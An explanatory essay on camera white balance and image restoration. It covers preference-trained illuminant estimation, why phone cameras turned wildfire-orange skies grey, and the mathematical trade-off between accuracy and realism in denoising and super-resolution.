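Afifi and colleagues trained one version of their model on neutral targets and another on preference targets. On the 400 test pictures, the average error was 1.84 degrees for the neutral version and 1.20 degrees for the preference version. The error fell similarly for the other learned methods in the table.

| Method | Average error, neutral | Average error, preference | Largest error, neutral | Largest error, preference |
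|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-world | 6.23 | 5.54 | 28.09 | 31.70 |
| White patch | 4.01 | 2.61 | 34.22 | 23.63 |
| FFCC | 2.62 | 1.50 | 48.97 | 18.60 |
| C5 | 1.95 | 1.25 | 16.78 | 9.23 |
| Time-aware model | 1.84 | 1.20 | 35.42 | 12.71 |

This does not show that preference-trained cameras are more accurate, because the average error also fell for white patch, a method with no training. White patch gives the same estimate for a picture whichever label the researchers score it against. Its error fell by about a third only because the labels had moved closer to its estimates.

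The answers changed because preferred illuminants occupy a narrower range of colours. The photographer's labels stay close to the orange-to-blue range of a glowing hot object, while the neutral targets include whatever light was in the scene, even a purple LED. Under a purple LED, dividing by a colour in the narrower range leaves the purple in the picture, which is presumably what the photographer wanted. It also removes the need to estimate exactly how purple the lamp was.

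Preference targets can lower an estimator's error even when the estimator is no better. Suppose three lights lie along a line at 0, 10 and 20 degrees (the neutral targets), and the photographer moves each one halfway towards the middle, to 5, 10 and 15 (the preference targets). An estimator that ignores the picture and always answers 10 has an average error of 6.7 degrees on the neutral targets and 3.3 on the preference targets. If an estimator that does use the picture mistakes the light at 20 for one at 12, its error is 8 degrees. The photographer's adjustment moves those two lights to 15 and 11, so the same mistake gives an error of only 4.

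The narrower range also means the model gains less from its other inputs. On the validation pictures, with areas under a second light masked out, removing the time of day from one version of the model raised its error from 1.63 to 1.83 degrees on the neutral target, but only from 1.09 to 1.13 degrees on the preference target.

A better comparison for the 1.20 is the phone's own white balance, which differs from the photographer's labels by 1.34 degrees across the whole dataset. By this measure, the new model improves on the phone's existing software by only about 0.14 degrees.

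None of these scores measures how far the preference-trained model's answers are from the actual light. If the test pictures are typical of the dataset, the labels are 2.67 degrees from neutral and the model's answers are 1.20 degrees from the labels. The answers must then be between about 1.5 and 3.9 degrees from neutral on average. The neutral-trained model's error is 1.84 degrees, so the preference-trained model's error could be slightly smaller or more than twice as large.

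### Learning a manufacturer's style

Preference targets are harder to reuse across cameras than neutral ones. Researchers can pool colour-chart measurements from many cameras because a grey patch is grey whichever camera photographs it. They can pool preference labels only if the labels for every camera reflect the same taste, which Zhao and colleagues consider impractical for large datasets. Zhao and colleagues instead leave the neutral estimator unchanged and add a small network that converts its output into a preferred estimate.

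To apply the mapping, the software first converts the neutral estimate from the camera's own colours into CIE XYZ, a standard colour space, using matrices that manufacturers already measure for each camera. It then expands the three XYZ numbers to ten by adding their squares and products. A network with 539 parameters turns these ten into a new colour, and the software converts that colour back into the camera's own values. The network takes 0.024 milliseconds on a Samsung S24 Ultra. Because it works in the standard space, engineers can train it on one camera and use it on others.

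The network's only input is the estimated colour of the light. It does not receive the picture or the time of day, so it treats a sunset and a bedside lamp identically if their estimated colours match. A photographer might want to keep the orange in the sunset but remove most of it from a picture of a document under the lamp. The network cannot learn to do that unless the neutral estimator happens to give the two scenes different colours.

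Zhao and colleagues trained the mapping on the S24 Ultra and tested it on 771 images, made by photographing 257 scenes with three cameras of the S25 Ultra. For both training and testing, they used the white balance that each phone had set automatically and stored with the raw image as the "ground truth", rather than labels from a photographer. They assumed that a manufacturer tunes successive phones to the same style, and checked this by photographing a colour chart under 12 lights. In the standard colour space, the new cameras' white balance differed from the old camera's by between 0.24 and 0.66 degrees on average, so Samsung does seem to have a consistent style.

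The mapping reproduced that style quite well. The table gives average errors in degrees, before and after the mapping, for two of the four neutral estimators tested.

| Camera | C5 alone | C5 with mapping | Grey-world alone | Grey-world with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2.77 | 1.34 | 3.60 | 1.14 |
| Telephoto | 3.90 | 2.10 | 4.53 | 1.77 |
| Super-telephoto | 4.18 | 2.45 | 4.87 | 1.89 |

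Grey-world, the rule from 1980, was a better starting point for imitating a Samsung phone than either of the two learned estimators on all three cameras, even though it is poor at measuring light. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its errors are regular, so the mapping can learn to correct them as well as add the style. Alternatively, the phones' own software may share some of these errors, in which case grey-world's estimates would be closer to the target from the start.

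Because the labels are the phone's own choices, if the phone estimates the light in a scene wrongly, its mistake becomes the correct answer, and an estimator that measured the light perfectly would be penalised. Zhao and colleagues could have used the photographer's labels to find such mistakes, but they used them only in a separate test on the S24 Ultra itself. There, C5 with the mapping had an average error of 1.44 degrees against the phone's choices and 1.56 against the photographer's. The two errors are close, as one would expect given how similar the two sets of labels are.

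### Memory, taste and brand in one label

The photographer's label reflects memory of the scene, which is the only part that could count as a record, although memory tends to exaggerate colour. It also reflects taste, because the instructions asked for an attractive picture, and it may reflect Samsung's house style, because the labelling software offered Samsung's own result as a starting point. The in-camera labels contain no particular person's memory of the scene, only the house style and whatever engineers built into it about how people see.

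At sunset, these influences probably all favour leaving some orange in the picture, so no one can tell from the label how much each contributed. They may conflict under greenish tube lighting, where a photographer could remember a faint green tint on everyone's face and prefer not to see it. The dataset records only one preferred colour per scene, without the reason for it. A network trained on these labels therefore learns the mixture of influences. The same happens to a reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement during training, when the ratings it is trained on mix motives in this way.

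It would help to have the photographer set one version to match the remembered scene and another to please. Starting the controls at a random colour would show how strongly the phone's suggestion had influenced the result. A photo-editing tool from the same Samsung laboratory offers some of this separation. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (Afifi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the user can choose between the phone's own white balance, a neutral estimate and a preferred version made with Zhao's mapping, or set the colour by hand. The tool can also store a compressed raw image inside the finished JPEG, so the user can change the choice later. But the preferred version still combines memory, taste and house style in a single colour, so a user who wants the sunset as somebody remembered it has to accept the other two as well.

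## Why phones photographed orange skies as grey

On 9 September 2020, people around San Francisco Bay woke to a dark orange sky. Wildfire smoke hung over the region at about 1,500 to 10,000 feet. According to ABC7 News' *Why does smoke turn the sky orange?* (2020), the ash reflected blue light and let yellow, orange and red through. Smithsonian Magazine's *Photographs Capture Eerie Skies That Cloaked the Bay Area* reports that the sun was still invisible at mid-morning and that drivers kept their headlights on all day.

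Many phones saved the orange sky as a much milder colour, and some others turned it grey. In Majalla's *Photography Has Gotten Climate Change Wrong from the Start*, an essay that first appeared in *The Atlantic*, Bogost describes photographing the sky with an iPhone and getting a pale yellow. Lowering the exposure did not bring the orange back. The journalist Sarah Frier posted pictures that Bogost likens to a misty sunrise, said she hadn't filtered them, and asked people to "imagine more orange".

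Several people photographed the scene with two devices. The Independent's *Those horrifying photos of San Francisco after wildfires could be even worse* mentions Teri Archibald, an artist who posted pictures of Daly City from a Canon camera and an iPhone. The sky in the iPhone picture looked more like grey smog. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, made a more informative comparison, photographing one view with an iPhone 11 Pro and a 2012 Canon 5D Mark III. In his post, which Futurism (2020) reproduces, he noted that automatic white balance was nothing new but that "the choices phones make today are more extreme". He had left the Canon on automatic white balance too, so a manual setting can't explain the difference.

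The results varied, however. Axios' *Smartphone cameras struggle to capture San Francisco's orange sky* (2020) included a Samsung Galaxy Note 20 photo that kept the orange. For Gizmodo's *Our Phones Are Color Correcting the Apocalypse*, a video producer took two pictures with the same iPhone, and the one taken outdoors was much more accurate than the one taken through a window. PetaPixel's *Smartphones are Ruining Wildfire Sky Photos with Auto White Balance* (2020) includes a complaint that a bright white house came out "orangish" even though the phone kept adjusting the colour. Full correction would have made the house white, so that phone seems to have removed only part of the tint.

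### New York in 2023, and newer phones

Smoke from Canadian fires often crosses the north-eastern United States too high for people to notice. In June 2023, according to NASA, a persistent area of low pressure near the coast steered smoke from Quebec south, and much of it reached ground level. Vice's *Your Phone Isn't Capturing the Reality of Wildfires. Here's How* describes the light in a New York apartment turning orange at about 2 p.m. on 7 June. A picture the writer took with a Google Pixel showed white walls and a greyish sky, as on any cloudy day. An instant-film camera, which has no automatic white balance, came closer to what the writer saw.

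The photographer Bob Sacha had the same trouble with an iPhone at the same hour, but captured the colour with a Sony camera on its daylight setting. Wasim Ahmad, who teaches journalism at Quinnipiac University, describes Sacha's pictures in Fstoppers' *The Day the White Balance Died*. Ahmad's own iPhone, drone, 360-degree camera and conventional cameras mostly made the day look normal, so the problem was not confined to phones. A reader replied that a Pixel 5a had captured the smoke rather well, and that the tint disappeared only when Google Photos applied its automatic adjustments.

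There is little evidence on whether newer phones do better. On 27 March 2026, winds ahead of Tropical Cyclone Narelle filled the air at Shark Bay, Western Australia, with iron-rich dust. A forecaster in PetaPixel's *Apocalyptic Scenes in Australia as the Sky Turns Red* (2026) compares the light under the thick cloud to "a panel of lighting" rather than a spotlight. Conditions were much like those in San Francisco, and the footage that circulated was vividly red. But people are more likely to share a red video than a grey one, and the reports don't establish which devices or settings produced the footage.

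Some viewers did not believe the Shark Bay footage. NDTV (2026) reports accusations that people had boosted the colour, which led others to add "no filter" to their captions, and GMA News' *Why did the skies in Shark Bay, Western Australia turn red?* mentions suspicions that AI was involved. A "no filter" caption is weak evidence that the colour is accurate, since Frier's photos of washed-out skies had no filter either.

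Rockwell (2025), in *Eastern Sierra Fall Color 2025*, reports more favourably on a newer phone. He praises an iPhone 17 Pro Max for keeping the last warm light of the day on a house, where most cameras' automatic white balance goes wrong. This is one photographer's opinion, and such light is much more common than an orange sky.

### How a correct estimate produces a grey sky

According to Bogost, the skies came out grey because the cameras had nothing to calibrate against. Everything in view was tinted, so the software treated the overall scene as neutral.

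Suppose, for illustration, that the smoke let through light with strengths of 1.0 in red, 0.5 in green and 0.2 in blue. The sensor could record this accurately, but every white wall and grey pavement in the raw image would have those same proportions, and nothing in the frame would show how white looked in ordinary light. Orange objects in white light could have produced the same numbers, but a whole street of orange objects is much less likely than orange light. A camera using the grey-world rule, which treats the average colour of a scene as grey, would therefore attribute the tint to the light, and would be roughly right. Dividing each colour channel by the estimated strength of the light would then make the walls white and the pavement grey, as white balance is supposed to do.

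The correction also made the sky grey, because the sky was the light source. On a clear day the sun supplies most of the light, so the correction roughly cancels the sun's colour and leaves the sky blue. On 9 September the smoke hid the sun and all the daylight came from the glowing sky, so the correction cancelled the sky's own colour. The same thing happens under ordinary cloud, where the sky really is grey, so the pictures looked like an overcast morning.

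| The camera divides by | Red, green and blue of the sky in the picture | The sky looks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary daylight (1.00, 1.00, 1.00) | 1.00, 0.50, 0.20 | orange |
| part of the smoke's tint (1.00, 0.71, 0.45) | 1.00, 0.71, 0.45 | pale orange |
| all of the smoke's tint (1.00, 0.50, 0.20) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | grey |

The middle row would explain the pale yellow and marigold skies. A camera might stop there because its designers chose to leave some warmth or capped the gains, or because the estimate was wrong.

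This is how white balance works in general. Any particular phone may work differently, but the makers' algorithms are not public. Apple (2021) says that Smart HDR 3, a feature of the iPhone 12 Pro, uses machine learning to adjust white balance, contrast, texture and saturation, but does not explain what data the software was trained on or what result it was designed to produce.

### Why the workarounds kept the orange

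A fixed daylight setting corresponds to the top row of the table. The camera applies the gains that suit ordinary daylight without estimating the colour of the light, so the sky stays orange. The orange may even look too strong, as it did in the daylight-balanced picture from Oakland. PetaPixel also recommends apps that save a raw image, which lets the photographer choose the white balance later.

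Gizmodo's writer tested an iPhone XS Max in a kitchen with warm lighting. The kitchen kept more of its real colour when the writer opened the camera app in the living room first than when the writer opened it in the kitchen. This is probably because the software carries over its estimate of the light's colour from earlier frames and changes it gradually. The writer therefore suggests pointing the phone at neutral indoor light and then quickly back at the sky.

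In New York, the designer Chris Vranos filmed the orange scene while holding up a laptop with a colour chart on its screen, and the phone's colours became more accurate. This worked because a laptop screen makes its own light, so its white stays white despite the smoke. If the phone's software uses that white as the reference, everything outside the screen keeps its orange. A printed chart should have made the colours less accurate, because it would have reflected the orange light, and a camera that used its grey patches as a reference would have removed more of the tint.

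Fowler advised putting something in the frame whose normal colour the software recognises, "like a human being". But a face under an orange sky reflects orange light, just as a printed chart does, so it should help the software measure the orange light and remove it, making the sky greyer. The advice could still work if the software had been removing too much orange, because a face would then look bluish and correcting it would warm the whole picture. It could also work if the manufacturer had tuned the camera to keep skin warm, since a single set of gains applies to both the sky and the face.

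Fowler gave no measurements, so it is hard to know how often the trick worked. A similar trick was still circulating in November 2026, when Tom's Guide's *I tried the viral 'hand in frame' iPhone hack* found that including a hand made iPhone photos more colourful. The colours evidently still depend on what else is in the picture.

Other advice was to add the colour back. The Los Angeles Times' *Wildfires turned Bay Area skies orange* (2020) suggested the iPhone's warm filters or its "warmth" slider. These can produce a convincing orange, but the photographer has to choose the amount by eye, and someone editing a week later has to rely on memory.

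### Was the phone trying to please?

A common explanation in 2020 was that phones favour pretty pictures over accurate ones. According to The Independent, Maurice Ramirez, a photographer for the town of Alameda, told SFGate that Apple's app was always "making everything look pretty" and would average out such an unusual colour. Jay Clendenin of the Los Angeles Times thought the software would identify the sky, treat the yellow as an error and probably turn it blue. WIRED's *Why your phone can't work out how to take a photo* (2020) argues that manufacturers build "desirability" into their processing, so that familiar houses and cars look typical.

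Any of this may be true of a particular phone, but the grey skies don't prove it. Grey-world would also have made the sky grey, though it contains no information about skies or what customers like. Any estimator that met its neutral target would have done the same, and the grey sky would have scored close to perfect on the researchers' usual measure.

A photographer who had stood under the orange sky and set a preference label afterwards would presumably have kept much of its colour. But such a label helps only if the training pictures include days like that one, and Afifi and colleagues list only sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather for their dataset. A mapping that uses only the estimated colour of the light might also treat light filtered through smoke like light from a household bulb.

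Futurism's explanation, that the phone expected a blue, overcast or night sky, also needs qualifying. A camera that assumes ordinary daylight divides by the colour of that light, which leaves an orange sky orange. The orange is lost when the camera assumes instead that the picture should have normal colours. The software probably assumed only that when everything in view has the same tint, the owner wants it removed. That is true in most kitchens, but it was wrong on 9 September because the tint was the reason people were taking pictures, and the built-in app gave them no way to tell the camera to keep it.

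The distinction matters for an estimator that uses the time of day, like the Samsung model. Its response to an orange sky at noon has to be inferred. The time would pull its estimate towards ordinary midday light, and if this effect were strong enough, the sky would stay orange in the photograph. With the figures in the table, an estimate of pure white would miss the true colour of the light by about 30 degrees, so the picture that people wanted would count among the model's worst errors.

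The model's other inputs could have the opposite effect. On a day dark enough for headlights, the sensitivity setting and shutter speed might match those used in a dim room, where orange light is normal even at midday if the curtains are drawn and a lamp is on. The model might then correctly estimate that the light is orange and remove the colour, producing a grey sky. A version trained on preference targets could produce a sky somewhere between orange and grey.

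### The feature worked as designed

In *Auto White Balance vs. Fiery Skies* (Daring Fireball, 2020), John Gruber calls the grey skies "not a bug, but a side effect" of a camera app made for ordinary consumers. Ahmad likewise describes the result as "mostly by design". People who want manual white balance can install a more specialised app, and many did; the makers of Halide, which offers it, reported significantly higher downloads.

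This is a convincing defence of the default, since a phone that left every lamp-lit dinner orange would annoy its owner far more often than one that spoils pictures of a wildfire. It is less convincing as a defence of offering no alternative. Google had removed manual white balance in Android 10, according to Gizmodo, and Apple's system had lacked it for much longer. Someone who woke to an orange sky had to find out why the pictures were wrong and install another app while the light was changing.

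The essay in Majalla gives the best reason to care about such a rare failure, which is that phone cameras serve as an aid to memory. It predicts that the dusty orange pictures will turn up months later among photographs of dinners and dogs. A picture of an ordinary cloudy morning contains little that its owner couldn't have guessed, but on 9 September the colour was the main thing worth recording. A photograph with a grey sky could have come from any cloudy day that year. The failure barely changes the average error, because one strange day accounts for very few of a year's photographs.

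News organisations have a related problem. The Los Angeles Times forbids its photographers to add colour and allows only minor adjustments for the "faithful reproduction of the original image". That works when the original resembles the scene. Ahmad, who teaches students to edit towards reality, had to pour colour back into pictures that the camera had "fixed". Under a strict reading of the newspaper's rule, the grey version would be the faithful one. (The paper notes that photojournalists don't typically work with phones, which makes the difficulty rarer.)

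The essay also proposes a "wildfire sky" setting alongside the existing ones for sun, shade and light bulbs. But cameras name these settings after the light whose colour they cancel, so the light-bulb setting removes a bulb's orange, and a wildfire setting that worked the same way would turn the sky grey. The daylight setting already keeps the sky orange, but the cameras built into iPhones and Pixels didn't offer it.

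## Why a sharp restored image must contain guesses

The phones that photographed San Francisco's orange sky as grey had recorded the orange and then removed it. A blurred licence plate is a harder problem, because the fine detail never reached the raw image. Image restoration, which includes denoising, deblurring and super-resolution, estimates the picture a better camera would have taken from the same spot. Researchers usually judge the result by how close it comes to that picture, so "faithful" here means true to the light the better camera would have recorded.

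Call the better picture *x* and the actual measurement *y*. Noise, blur and coarse pixels turn *x* into *y* and lose information on the way, so many different scenes could have produced the same measurement. The *posterior* is the spread of scenes that fit *y*, with a probability for each. Bayes' rule gives those probabilities, up to a constant:

probability of *x* given *y* ∝ prior probability of *x* × probability that *x* would produce *y*

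The first factor is the software's prior, and the second describes the camera. Nobody can write out the posterior for a real photograph, but the difficulty arises even with only two possible scenes.

### A digit that could be a 3 or an 8

Suppose a smudge covers the left side of a digit on a form. The visible part fits a 3 and an 8 equally well, but 3s are more common in that box, so the digit is a 3 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. The two shapes differ only in the strokes that close the left side of the 8. If ink has the value 1 and paper 0, each pixel in those strokes is 1 with probability 0.4.

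Software that minimises the average squared error gives these pixels the value 0.4, the probability-weighted average of the two possibilities. The restored image shows a 3 with pale grey strokes on the left. Nobody writes digits like that, but 0.4 gives the lowest possible average squared error in each disputed pixel, 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Always printing a 3 avoids the blur but is wrong 40% of the time. *Posterior sampling* also avoids the blur. It picks a candidate at random according to its probability, so it prints a 3 60% of the time and an 8 40% of the time. It is wrong when it prints a 3 and the true digit is an 8 (0.6 × 0.4), or prints an 8 and the true digit is a 3 (0.4 × 0.6), which adds up to 48% of the time.

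| The software prints | Wrong digit | Average squared error per disputed pixel | A stack of restored forms contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| the grey average | no clear digit | 0.24 | blurred digits |
| always a 3 | 40% | 0.40 | clear 3s and no 8s |
| a random draw from the posterior | 48% | 0.48 | clear digits, 60% of them 3s |

Posterior sampling picks the wrong digit most often, but only its stack of forms looks normal. The grey average has the advantage that each stroke's darkness matches the probability that the writer made it. But a viewer can't tell a doubtful stroke from one that the writer made faintly.

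In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) ran a similar test with real handwriting. They picked 100 small images at random from a collection of 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, added heavy noise, and restored them in two ways. The least-squares estimates were blurry. Choosing the most probable image gave sharp results, but more of them were blank as the noise increased. This is probably because the collection holds thousands of identical blanks and only one copy of most digits, so a blank is the most probable image when the noise hides nearly everything.

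### The trade-off between distortion and realism

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is general. They define distortion as the average difference between the restored image and the true one, using any measure of difference. Realism, which they call perceptual quality, ignores the true image. It compares all the restored images with all real images, and one way to measure it is to ask how often the best possible judge could tell which group an image came from. If the judge sees equal numbers of both, the success rate is

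½ + ½ × (total variation distance between the two groups)

The distance is 0 if the groups have the same mix of images and 1 if they have no image in common. On the smudged forms, the judge would spot the grey averages every time. If the software always printed a 3, the judge would call every 8 real and every 3 restored, and be right 70% of the time. If the software used posterior sampling, the judge could do no better than guess at random.

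According to the theorem, the best realism that any method can achieve either improves or stays the same as the permitted distortion rises. Where it improves, a method already at this limit can gain realism only by accepting more distortion. A method far from the limit can still gain realism while reducing distortion.

When a smudged digit is 60% likely to be a 3 and 40% likely to be an 8, the software makes the fewest mistakes by always printing a 3. But a realistic stack of forms needs some 8s, and nothing in the smudges shows where they belong. Each time the software prints an 8 instead of a 3, its chance of being wrong rises from 40% to 60%.

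A better measure of distortion would not remove the problem. Blau and Michaeli prove that, when each measurement has a single best answer, a measure that favours realistic outputs for one mix of scenes and noise can stop doing so after an arbitrarily small change to that mix. However, they find that the trade-off is milder for measures that respond to what a picture shows instead of comparing it pixel by pixel.

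The curve that marks this limit usually bends inwards, because tossing a coin to choose between two restoration methods gives the average of their distortions and, for most measures of realism, a result at least as realistic as their average. As a result, a method with nearly minimal distortion must lose a lot of realism to reduce distortion slightly further, and a method that is already very realistic must lose a lot of accuracy to become slightly more so.

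To see whether real software behaved this way, Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods that enlarged pictures by a factor of four. For each of six distortion measures, they plotted distortion against an automatic estimate of realism. In every plot, the corner for low distortion and high realism was empty. The proof shows that part of that corner will stay empty. The plots alone could not show this, because it was possible that nobody had yet built a good enough method.

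### What full realism costs

Blau and Michaeli also showed that full realism never has to cost more than twice the least possible squared error, because posterior sampling achieves it at exactly that price. In the digit example, 0.48 is twice 0.24. Often there is a cheaper way. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found an exact formula for the lowest possible price:

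*D*(*P*) = *D*\* + (max(*P*\* − *P*, 0))²

*D*\* is the least possible average squared error. *P* is the permitted distance between the restored images as a group and real images as a group, so *P* = 0 means full realism. *P*\* is the distance between the two groups for the least-error method. Both are Wasserstein-2 distances. If each group of images were a pile of sand, this would be the smallest root-mean-square distance the grains could travel when someone reshapes one pile into the other.

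The formula holds for any kind of scene because the error splits into two parts. A restoration method knows only *y*, so its average squared error equals *D*\* plus the average squared distance between its output and the least-error answer. Only a better measurement can reduce *D*\*. Freirich and colleagues show that the second part is smallest when the method moves in a straight line from the least-error answer towards realistic images. Stopping at distance *P* from the real images means moving a distance of *P*\* − *P*, which adds (*P*\* − *P*)² to the average squared error.

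As an example, let *x* be the brightness of one pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *y* = *x* + *n*, where *n* is noise with the same mean and variance.

The estimate with the least average squared error is *y* ÷ 2, because half the variance of *y* comes from the scene and half from noise. Its error is *x* − *y*/2 = (*x* − *n*)/2, and the average square of that error is (1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

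The least-error answers have variance 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so their standard deviation is 0.707, while the real brightnesses have a standard deviation of 1. The Wasserstein-2 distance between two bell curves with the same centre is the difference between their standard deviations, so *P*\* = 0.293. A fully realistic restoration therefore has an average squared error of at least 0.5 + 0.293² = 0.586. Multiplying *y* by 0.707 instead of 0.5 achieves this minimum, because it restores the missing spread.

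Given *y*, the possible values of *x* form a bell curve centred on *y* ÷ 2 with variance 0.5. Posterior sampling picks a random value from this curve. The picked value and the true value each have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the centre, and they vary independently, so the average squared error is 1.0.

| Method | Answer when *y* is 2 | Average squared error | Standard deviation of the answers |
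|---|---|---|---|
| Least error | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.71 |
| Halfway blend | 1.21 | 0.521 | 0.85 |
| Cheapest full realism | 1.41 | 0.586 | 1.00 |
| Posterior sampling | random, within 0.71 of 1.00 about two times in three | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Posterior sampling has the same error, 1.0, as leaving the noisy measurement alone, so it removes the look of noise without bringing the value any closer to the truth. The halfway blend averages the lowest-error answer overall with the lowest-error realistic answer. It closes half the gap in realism while adding only a quarter of the extra error that full realism requires.

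Least-error restorations also look flat because they vary less than real scenes do. *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) points out that the variance of real scenes equals the variance of the least-error answers plus the average variance of the posterior. In the example, that is 1 = 0.5 + 0.5. The least-error picture therefore leaves out the variation that the measurement didn't determine, and so loses contrast and texture.

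Freirich and colleagues proved in general that weighted averages of the least-error output and the best fully realistic one reach every point along the limit. They then blended the outputs of two super-resolution networks, EDSR, which had the lowest error of the 12 methods they tested, and ESRGAN, which was trained to produce realistic texture. A blend with 12% EDSR had almost the same error as another network, SRGAN (18.15 against 18.09), and came closer to the statistics of real images, so SRGAN had more error than its level of realism required.

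### Detail that the measurement misses completely

Multiplying *y* by 0.707 involves no randomness and adds contrast but no new pattern, so it invents no detail. That is enough in this example, which has one measured value for each value the software wants to recover. A picture enlarged four times in each direction has sixteen pixels for every measured one, so making it sharp requires detail that scaling the measured values can't supply.

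If a camera records only the average of two neighbouring pixels whose brightnesses vary independently, each with variance 1, the least-error estimate gives both pixels that average, which blurs them together. The expected squared error, added over the two pixels, is 1. Real neighbouring pixels differ, so a realistic picture needs a difference between them, but the measurement contains no information about which pixel is brighter or by how much, so the software has to make the difference up. A random difference of the usual size raises the expected error from 1 to 2. The formula shows that no fully realistic restoration can have a smaller error here, because *D*\* and *P*\* are both 1.

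Freirich and colleagues show the same thing for bell-curve distributions in general. If the measurement has as many independent values as the picture, the best realistic method can be a fixed calculation. If it has fewer, their solution adds random noise to fill in the rest. Posterior sampling is the best way to reach full realism only when the measurement captures some aspects of the scene perfectly and others not at all, as with the two pixels. They think such measurements are rare in practice.

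Pixels in real images are related to one another. An edge that runs through the measured values probably continues between them, and a good prior uses such regularities to narrow the posterior. This is why learned super-resolution works better than just enlarging the pixels. But a sharp picture still has to contain guesses about any detail the regularities don't determine. Software can make these guesses by a fixed rule, so that the same photograph always gives the same result, but the added texture still doesn't come from the scene.

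### How uncertainty limits realistic restoration

*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) approaches the same problem through information theory. It measures the uncertainty of a quantity as *entropy power*, the variance of a bell curve with the same entropy, or unpredictability, as that quantity. The *inherent uncertainty* of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the true scene once the measurement is known. It would be zero if the measurement determined the scene completely, and it is 0.5 in the one-pixel example.

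A restored image has an uncertainty of its own, the entropy power of its error for a given measurement. Cohen and colleagues proved that this is at least

η × inherent uncertainty, with η = 2*e*^(2*P*/*d*) − √((2*e*^(2*P*/*d*) − 1)² − 1)

Here *P* is the gap in realism, measured by the Rényi divergence, and *d* is the number of values in the picture. With no demand for realism, η is close to 1. With perfect realism, *P* is 0 and η is 2, so the uncertainty is at least double the inherent amount. η falls quickly as the demand relaxes, to about 1.75 when the gap per value, *P*/*d*, is 0.01 and about 1.53 when it is 0.05. In a picture with many values, a given total gap is very small per value, so even a small improvement in realism can raise the uncertainty sharply.

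The doubling occurs because Cohen and colleagues judge realism separately for each measurement, as if the judge saw the degraded picture beside the restored one. To pass this test, the restored images for each *y* must vary exactly as the possible scenes do. The output and the true scene are then two independent draws from the same posterior, so the error between them includes the unpredictability of both. In the one-pixel example, the uncertainty rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

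This is a stricter test than Blau and Michaeli's, which explains why full realism gave an error of only 0.586 under theirs. Multiplying *y* by 0.707 gives the right overall spread of answers, but it always gives the same answer for the same *y*, even though different real scenes can produce that measurement. A judge who saw many pairs of measurements and answers could notice this. A phone's owner usually sees only the finished picture, so the milder test seems closer to ordinary use, and the doubling overstates the error needed to satisfy that owner.

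Cohen and colleagues use "uncertainty" and "hallucination" almost interchangeably, which the mathematics doesn't justify. Entropy power measures how much an error varies, so an error that is always the same doesn't affect it. Software that stamped the same crack into every X-ray would have the least possible uncertainty on this measure, even though the crack would be invented. The theorem shows that per-measurement realism requires unpredictable errors, but not that software with predictable errors invents nothing.

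In experiments on super-resolution and on filling in missing areas, no method combined high realism with low uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues plotted an upper bound on the uncertainty because entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images. A direct estimate on 9-by-9-pixel patches gave similar results.

### What the theorems leave open

All these results concern averages over many scenes. They show that a realistic restoration method must make a certain amount of error, but not that a particular eyelash or digit is wrong. A picture with a small average error can still have one false character on a licence plate, because a few pixels hardly affect the average.

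Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, start from a collection of possible scenes and a limit on the noise, then find all the scenes that could have produced one particular measurement. The distance between the two most different of these scenes shows how wrong a picture restored from that measurement could be. If two scenes 10 units apart both fit the measurement, any single picture is at least 5 units from one of them, however good the software is.

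The same reasoning explains how false details arise. Suppose two scenes are identical except for a small mark that barely changes the measurement. Software that reproduces the mark perfectly where it exists will tend to add it where it doesn't, because the two measurements are almost the same. Iagaru and colleagues call this "detail transfer". They also prove that if a method's outputs always belong to the collection and fit the measurement, the method can't transfer a detail larger than the greatest distance between any two scenes that fit the same measurement.

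The approach was tested on handwritten digits, medical scans and satellite images. It needs no true image for comparison, so it can be used on new measurements. It estimates how large a false detail could be, but does not show whether a given detail is false. If the collection contains no scene like the one in front of the camera, the estimated limit could be too low.

The theorems also assume a fixed measurement, but a camera maker can often improve the measurement. Merging a burst of frames, as HDR+ does, divides the noise variance by the number of frames. In the one-pixel example, this gives these errors.

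| Frames | Least error | Cheapest full realism | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.222 |

With one frame, full realism adds at least 17% to the lowest possible error. With eight frames it adds 3%, and that error is already less than a quarter as large. Zilberstein and colleagues likewise found that, in photographs of faces, the choice between accuracy and realism mattered little at low noise and a lot at high noise. Extra frames don't help with the two pixels if each frame records the same average. In that case the camera needs a finer sensor or a longer lens, or it has to move slightly between frames so that each one samples different points.

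### Letting the user choose

No single balance between low error and realism suits every purpose, so several systems published in 2026 let the user choose one without retraining the software. Zilberstein and colleagues trained a single network with an extra setting that ranges from the estimate with the least error to images that resemble real ones. They proved that the setting follows the theoretical limit exactly for a bell-curve distribution with equal variance in every direction.

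The evidence for photographs came from experiments. In one test, the software reconstructed animal faces from which 90% of the pixels were missing. Moving the setting from the accurate end to the realistic end raised the squared error by about half and reduced FID, a standard estimate of the distance between two collections of images, from 13.5 to 9.1. The setting was less dependable when the missing pixels formed one large square, where moving it further near the realistic end did not always help.

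Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models*, restore images in two stages. The software first finds the most probable picture, which they treat as an approximation to the one with the least error. It then adds a chosen amount of noise and removes it by approximate posterior sampling, so more noise leaves more room for new detail. When they enlarged everyday photographs fourfold, the second stage raised the squared error by about 13% but improved FID from 107.6 to 87.2.

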